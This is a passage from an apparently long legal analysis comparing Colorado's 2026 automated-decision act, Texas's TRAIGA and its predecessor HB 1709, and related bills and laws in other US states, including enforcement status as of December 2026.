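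Deployers must give notice before using a covered tool, but a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including the tool's name and the sources of the data. The person can have wrong facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for "meaningful human review" by someone with the training and authority to change the decision, who must consider the evidence and not simply default to the tool's output. The deployer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it can argue that review would cost too much, which the old test of technical feasibility did not allow.

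Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the act applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits. However, most insurers count as compliant if they follow the state's existing insurance rules, and the act exempts most health-care providers except as employers.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If the office thinks a company can fix a violation, it must give the company 60 days to do so before enforcing the law, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

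The act relies on Colorado's existing discrimination laws rather than adding its own ban. It provides that both developers and deployers may be liable under those laws, and that a court must divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or agreed. Contracts that make one party pay for the other's discrimination are generally void, so a large vendor generally cannot use its terms of service to shift its liability to a small employer. These rules may help a rejected applicant more than anything in the 2024 Act, which did not address who should pay damages. But the applicant still has to prove discrimination, and must do so without the annual assessments the 2024 Act would have required, which might have contained evidence.

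### The comparison with credit reporting

The new model has an American precedent in the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law on credit and background reports. A lender or employer that turns someone down because of such a report must notify them and name the agency that supplied it. The person can then see the report and dispute mistakes. Colorado's process is very similar. After an adverse outcome, people receive a notice and can access and correct their data. Under both laws, people can challenge facts about themselves more easily than judgements based on those facts.

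The 2026 Act also refers directly to the FCRA. A lender that sends the notices required by the FCRA and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another federal law, does not need to send a separate one for Colorado, provided the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. To meet them, lenders will probably have to add a few lines about the tool and the person's rights.

The comparison works less well for developers. The FCRA requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and people can sue them if they don't. Colorado's new law requires developers to describe a tool's known limitations, but it sets no standard of accuracy and creates no new right to sue. The FCRA also doesn't require a lender to reconsider an application after an error is corrected. Colorado's human review is closer to the GDPR's right to human intervention in certain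 fully automated decisions, so the new law resembles European as well as American regulation.

### The employer's three tools again

The Denver employer that scores 400 résumés and interviews 20 applicants is still covered, since scoring is one of the act's examples of material influence. It can now notify all 400 with a statement on its recruitment page. It must give each of the 380 it rejects an explanation within 30 days, and they can ask for corrections and a human review. The employer might argue that reopening a decision is not commercially reasonable once it has filled the job. It does not need a risk programme or an impact assessment.

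A tool that only summarises résumés for a recruiter was probably high-risk under the 2024 Act. It is now exempt, provided that it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This brings Colorado closer to the result under the EU's exemption for preparatory tasks, though the wording differs. The replacement act also excludes advertising, so an employer has no duties under it for letting a social media platform choose who sees a vacancy.

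### The position in December 2026

The act requires Attorney General Phil Weiser to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. His office first proposed rules on 11 August and promised a revised draft by 23 September, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It released the revision on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, but does not appear to have published final rules by early December. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes the start date as conditional on finished rules, but the act contains no such condition and takes effect on 1 January regardless.

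Much of the argument is about "materially influence", which replaced the phrase that had divided the task force. The August proposal offered two tests for it, and Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that companies could escape the act more easily under the second. Weiser's October draft adopts the second test but still presumes material influence whenever a decision-maker reviewed an output about a person and reached a result consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

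Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may agree with a score for separate reasons. That is a fair description of the risk, but the employer has the evidence of how the recruiter decided, and the act expressly allows Weiser to create presumptions.

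The Chamber's other objections vary in strength. The draft would make companies name each source of personal data, which is possible only if they know where their vendors got it. Tracing data through several brokers could be very difficult, and the act limits this disclosure to what the developer has passed on. On human review, Crenshaw maintains that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the definition also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence and understand the main factors behind the output.

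Consumer groups want stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the October hearing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups asked for more time to comply. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber replies that such a statement is not binding, a reasonable concern because Weiser leaves office in January 2027.

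For now, the court order matters more than any promise of leniency. As of 16 November, the docket showed no request from xAI for an injunction and no ruling, so the ban on enforcement remained in place and covered the 2026 Act too. xAI may have less to challenge now that the duty of care and the diversity exemption are gone. It could also keep Grok largely outside the act by not marketing it for consequential decisions and by prohibiting that use in its terms. Until the court rules or changes its order, Weiser and any successor cannot act on violations, and nobody else has the power to enforce the new duties. The state also could not later punish violations that occurred while the order was in force. People can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws.

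## Texas and the other states: from high-risk systems to intent

Texas gave up on regulating high-risk systems a year before Colorado did. On 23 December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the working group's steering committee, filed House Bill 1709, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Six months later the governor signed a very different bill with the same name.

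### House Bill 1709

Fortune (2025) described Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* as a ban on some uses of AI combined with heavy obligations for high-risk systems. The obligations mostly followed Colorado's AI Act. The bill required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to write annual impact assessments. It also exempted tools that detect decision-making patterns, using Colorado's wording rather than the EU's.

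Texas covered more kinds of decision than Colorado, including criminal sentencing, utilities, transport and elections. But a system was a "substantial factor" only if it weighed more heavily than anything else in the decision. Texas also exempted small businesses altogether, using the federal definition, which in some industries includes firms with over a thousand employees. The duty of care protected "consumers", a term that excluded people acting in an employment context, so it is unclear whether the duty would have helped job applicants.

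Much of the rest of HB 1709 came from Europe. The bill gave duties to distributors, a category that is in the EU AI Act but not in Colorado's law. A deployer counted as a developer if it put its own trademark on a high-risk system or gave another system a new, high-risk purpose, as in Article 25 of the EU Act. People could obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision that harmed their "health, safety, or fundamental rights", and both phrases also appear in Article 86.

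HB 1709's borrowing from the EU Act is clearest in its banned uses. Article 5 of the EU Act prohibits "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" that materially distort behaviour, and HB 1709 repeated the phrase and most of the sentence around it. It also had versions of the European bans on social scoring, on exploiting people's "specific social or economic situation", and on inferring traits such as political opinions from biometric data. The biometric ban kept the European exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data.

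Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) called the bill "modeled after" the EU law, and large parts of the bill do take their wording from that law. If the Future of Privacy Forum had no part in the bill, as its chief executive said, then that wording reached Texas without the Forum's help, which weakens Ball's case against the Forum.

### The second bill

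Capriglione hoped HB 1709 would be a "blueprint" for other states and nations, Texas Scorecard reported. In March 2025 he instead filed a much shorter bill, House Bill 149. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) attributes the change to industry opposition and the Trump administration's stance on AI. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since Vice President Vance had attacked European-style regulation in February, but it does not show which factor mattered more.

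HB 149 had no high-risk category, and the enacted text does not require impact assessments or risk management policies, or grant rights to an explanation and an appeal. Legislators made further cuts after March. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as filed, defined "sensitive personal attributes", a term the final act does not mention.

Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June 2025 with some reluctance. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with federal funding at stake. Abbott wrote in his signing message that if the ban passed, state agencies should do whatever was necessary to protect that funding.

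### What TRAIGA prohibits

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. Its definition of AI is close to the shortened OECD definition in Colorado's 2024 Act. TRAIGA bans the following uses.

| Prohibited use | Applies to | Intent required |
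|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Anyone | The system "intentionally aims" to do so |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate |
| Infringing federal constitutional rights | Anyone | Sole intent |
| Producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone | Sole intent |
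| Sexual conversation while imitating a child | Anyone | Intentional development or distribution |
| Social scoring | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data or scraped images without consent, where the gathering infringes a legal right | Government bodies | Purpose of identifying a specific person |

The "sole intent" test is very hard to meet. A general image generator has many lawful uses, so its developer could hardly have the sole intent of producing illegal deepfakes, even if users make them every day. HB 1709, by contrast, would have banned any system "capable of producing" such images, which might have covered most image generators on sale.

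The discrimination ban states that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". A court can still treat unequal results as evidence, but the attorney general also needs other evidence, such as an email or an instruction to the vendor. Driscoll sees a conflict between this rule and the act's instruction to interpret it broadly. The conflict is probably small, because courts usually give a specific rule priority over a general instruction.

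### The same bans in Europe and Texas

Texas kept two of the European categories, manipulation and social scoring, but changed what someone has to prove.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | HB 1709 | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: what counts | Techniques with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour | The same | An intentional aim of encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| Manipulation: harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Significant harm, caused or likely | Not required |
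| Social scoring: who may not do it | Public and private bodies | Public and private bodies | Government bodies |
| Social scoring: what counts | A score that leads to unfavourable treatment, either in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour | Intent to determine a score | Intent to assign a score that results, or may result, in either kind of treatment or in a violation of legal rights |

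Article 5 lets a regulator act against a manipulative system because of its effects, whatever its maker intended. Suppose an app uses deceptive prompts to push compulsive gamblers into debts they would not otherwise have taken on. The EU ban could cover it if the harm is significant. TRAIGA's manipulation ban would not, unless the app was meant to encourage self-harm, violence or a crime. But TRAIGA prohibits a chatbot designed to encourage suicide even if it has never harmed anyone and is unlikely to.

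HB 1709's social-scoring ban left out the two kinds of unfavourable treatment in Article 5 of the EU act, so it might have covered almost any rating of people by their behaviour. The final act restored both, in wording close to the EU's, but limited the ban to government. A landlord in Texas can therefore score tenants on their social media posts without violating it. A public university can too, because the act's definition of a government body excludes universities and hospital districts.

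### State agencies and the sandbox

Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even when it is obvious, but can do so through a hyperlink. Health-care providers must tell patients if they use AI in their treatment. The act also requires the state's Department of Information Resources to collect information on how each agency uses AI. However, the final version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* frees an agency from any duty it has not received specific funding to carry out.

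The act sets up a regulatory sandbox, in which approved companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without the usual licences. The state cannot punish them for breaking rules it has waived, but it cannot waive the act's bans. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. A new seven-member AI council can study the law and advise legislators but, unlike the council proposed in HB 1709, cannot make binding rules.

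### Enforcement and defences

Only the attorney general can sue, although other state agencies can penalise a licence-holder after a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends it. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, twice as long as in HB 1709. If it does so, documents the fix and changes its policies, there is no case. Otherwise the penalties are:

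- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have fixed;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it could not;
- $2,000 to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

Texas's 60-day grace period is unusually generous for a law about intentional wrongdoing. A company that deliberately discriminates can still use the period if it can fix the violation, whereas Colorado's 2026 Act denies its grace period to companies that knowingly break the law.

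A company is not liable when somebody else uses its system for a banned purpose. It also has a defence if it discovers a violation through user feedback, testing or state guidelines, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework such as NIST's. This defence is odd in a law based on intent, because a company usually knows what it intended without testing. It makes more sense as a remnant of HB 1709, which dealt with accidental harm.

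The act also presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but no remaining provision of the chapter requires it. The act gives this presumption to every defendant, although Driscoll tells lawyers that companies earn it by following the NIST framework or by finding violations themselves. Under the act, following the framework is not a defence on its own.

### A biased résumé score in Texas

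Suppose the employer in the earlier example is in Dallas rather than Denver. It uses the vendor's tool to score 400 résumés and interviews 20 people. The vendor trained the tool on data from a mostly male workforce, so it ranks women lower. Neither company intended or noticed this.

This does not violate TRAIGA. The employer does not have to tell the applicants about the tool, explain the 380 rejections or check the scores for bias. A rejected woman could still bring a disparate-impact claim under federal employment law, if she could get the evidence.

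If the employer had asked the vendor to rank women lower, the employer would clearly violate TRAIGA. The case is harder if the employer learns of the pattern and keeps the tool because it is cheap. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination under the Constitution means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts read TRAIGA the same way, knowing about the bias would not be enough to establish a violation.

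Even reporting the employer might be difficult. The act provides an online complaint form for "consumers", whom it again defines to exclude people acting in an employment context. The attorney general's power under TRAIGA to demand documents also depends on a complaint through that form.

### Should the law depend on intent?

Capriglione presented the first bill as "balancing innovation with public interest". The argument for targeting misuse is that it strikes this balance better, because companies with lawful aims avoid the annual paperwork and the state can concentrate on the worst conduct. Companies can also judge whether they are complying more easily than under a duty of reasonable care, since they usually know whether they are trying to discriminate. Driscoll adds that TRAIGA is less exposed to the federal campaign against state AI laws, because it neither requires bias testing nor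 makes companies alter a model's output.

The objection is that intent is hard to prove, particularly with software that learned its behaviour from data. The documents TRAIGA lists for investigators mostly describe the system itself, including its training data, outputs and known limitations. They seldom show why a company built it that way, though the attorney general can also request anything else reasonably necessary.

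A larger problem is that legislators set out to address more than intentional misuse. In its analysis of HB 149, the Texas Legislature cited testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". A law based on intent does very little about inadvertent harm. The bans are reasonable, but they do not replace the checks in HB 1709.

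### Enforcement so far

Driscoll reports that by 5 June 2026 nobody had faced a lawsuit or penalty under TRAIGA, the council had issued no guidance, and no sandbox participants had been announced.

On 23 October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's safety, but under other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists two counts, one under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a state law on children's online safety. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton wants the court to block minors from ChatGPT and appoint an evaluator who must approve new models.

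One allegation, that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, seems to fit TRAIGA's manipulation ban, but Paxton would have to show that OpenAI intended this. Driscoll points out that the deceptive practices law has a lower standard of proof, and that Paxton's office used it in 2024 to settle with Pieces Technologies, a health-care AI company, over claims about accuracy. For now, that older consumer law appears more useful than TRAIGA against AI companies.

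Paxton's successor may take a different approach. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the election for attorney general in November, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*.

### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia came closest to joining Colorado. Its legislature passed House Bill 2094, which copied the EU's exemptions for high-risk systems, on 20 February 2025. Davis Polk notes that people saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March. In his *Governor's Veto*, he called the bill "burdensome" and stressed the state's efforts to attract start-ups.

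Consumer advocates also opposed it. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argues that the bill's loopholes would have made it almost meaningless in practice. Its sponsors had narrowed it so much that it lost some of its natural supporters, but the governor still vetoed it.

In Connecticut, where Colorado's model originated, the Senate passed versions of Senator James Maroney's Senate Bill 2 in 2024 and 2025. Governor Ned Lamont opposed both, and the House did not vote on either. In 2026 the state instead enacted Senate Bill 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, a broad law that also covers subjects such as online subscriptions.

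Connecticut's rules on automated decisions apply only to employment. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that the rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and that the law does not mention algorithmic discrimination. The duties cover systems that employers deploy from 1 October 2027. According to Ogletree Deakins, employers must tell applicants and employees when a tool makes a decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. Colorado took that phrase from Connecticut but has since dropped it.

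Connecticut's law also prevents employers from citing their reliance on an AI tool as a defence to a discrimination claim. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. According to Shipman & Goodwin, the attorney general may give employers 60 days to fix violations that occur by the end of 2027. The duties start in October 2027, so this option covers only the first three months.

### Other states

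Legislators in six more states introduced bills on high-risk or automated decisions in 2025. Two members of the working group's steering committee, Katie Fry Hester and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced the Maryland and New York Senate bills.

| State | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Senate Bill 2203 | Did not pass in 2025; stayed pending for 2026 |
| Maryland | Senate Bill 936 | Died when the session ended in April 2025 |
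| Nebraska | Legislative Bill 642 | Did not pass in 2025; stayed pending for 2026 |
| New Mexico | House Bill 60 | Died when the session ended in March 2025 |
| New York | Senate Bill 1169, Assembly Bill 768 | Did not pass in 2025; stayed pending for 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 1916 | Did not pass in 2025; stayed pending for 2026 |

None of the pending bills appears to have become law since.

Illinois has a narrower law, House Bill 3773, which took effect on the same day as TRAIGA. Unlike TRAIGA, it bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even if they don't intend to discriminate. The biased résumé score that is lawful under TRAIGA could therefore violate Illinois's law. The law also requires employers to tell workers and applicants about the AI.

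California has regulated automated decisions through its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The state's privacy agency completed the rules in September 2025, and businesses must comply with those on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. These cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They would cover an employer that interviews the 20 applicants its software scores highest without further review, but not one whose recruiter properly reviews the applications and can overrule the scores.

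Businesses must give notice before using such a tool, explain its decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California also requires a risk assessment, the nearest surviving equivalent of Colorado's impact assessment. But its rules impose no general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination.

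As of December 2026, no state appears to have a law on the 2024 Colorado pattern in force.
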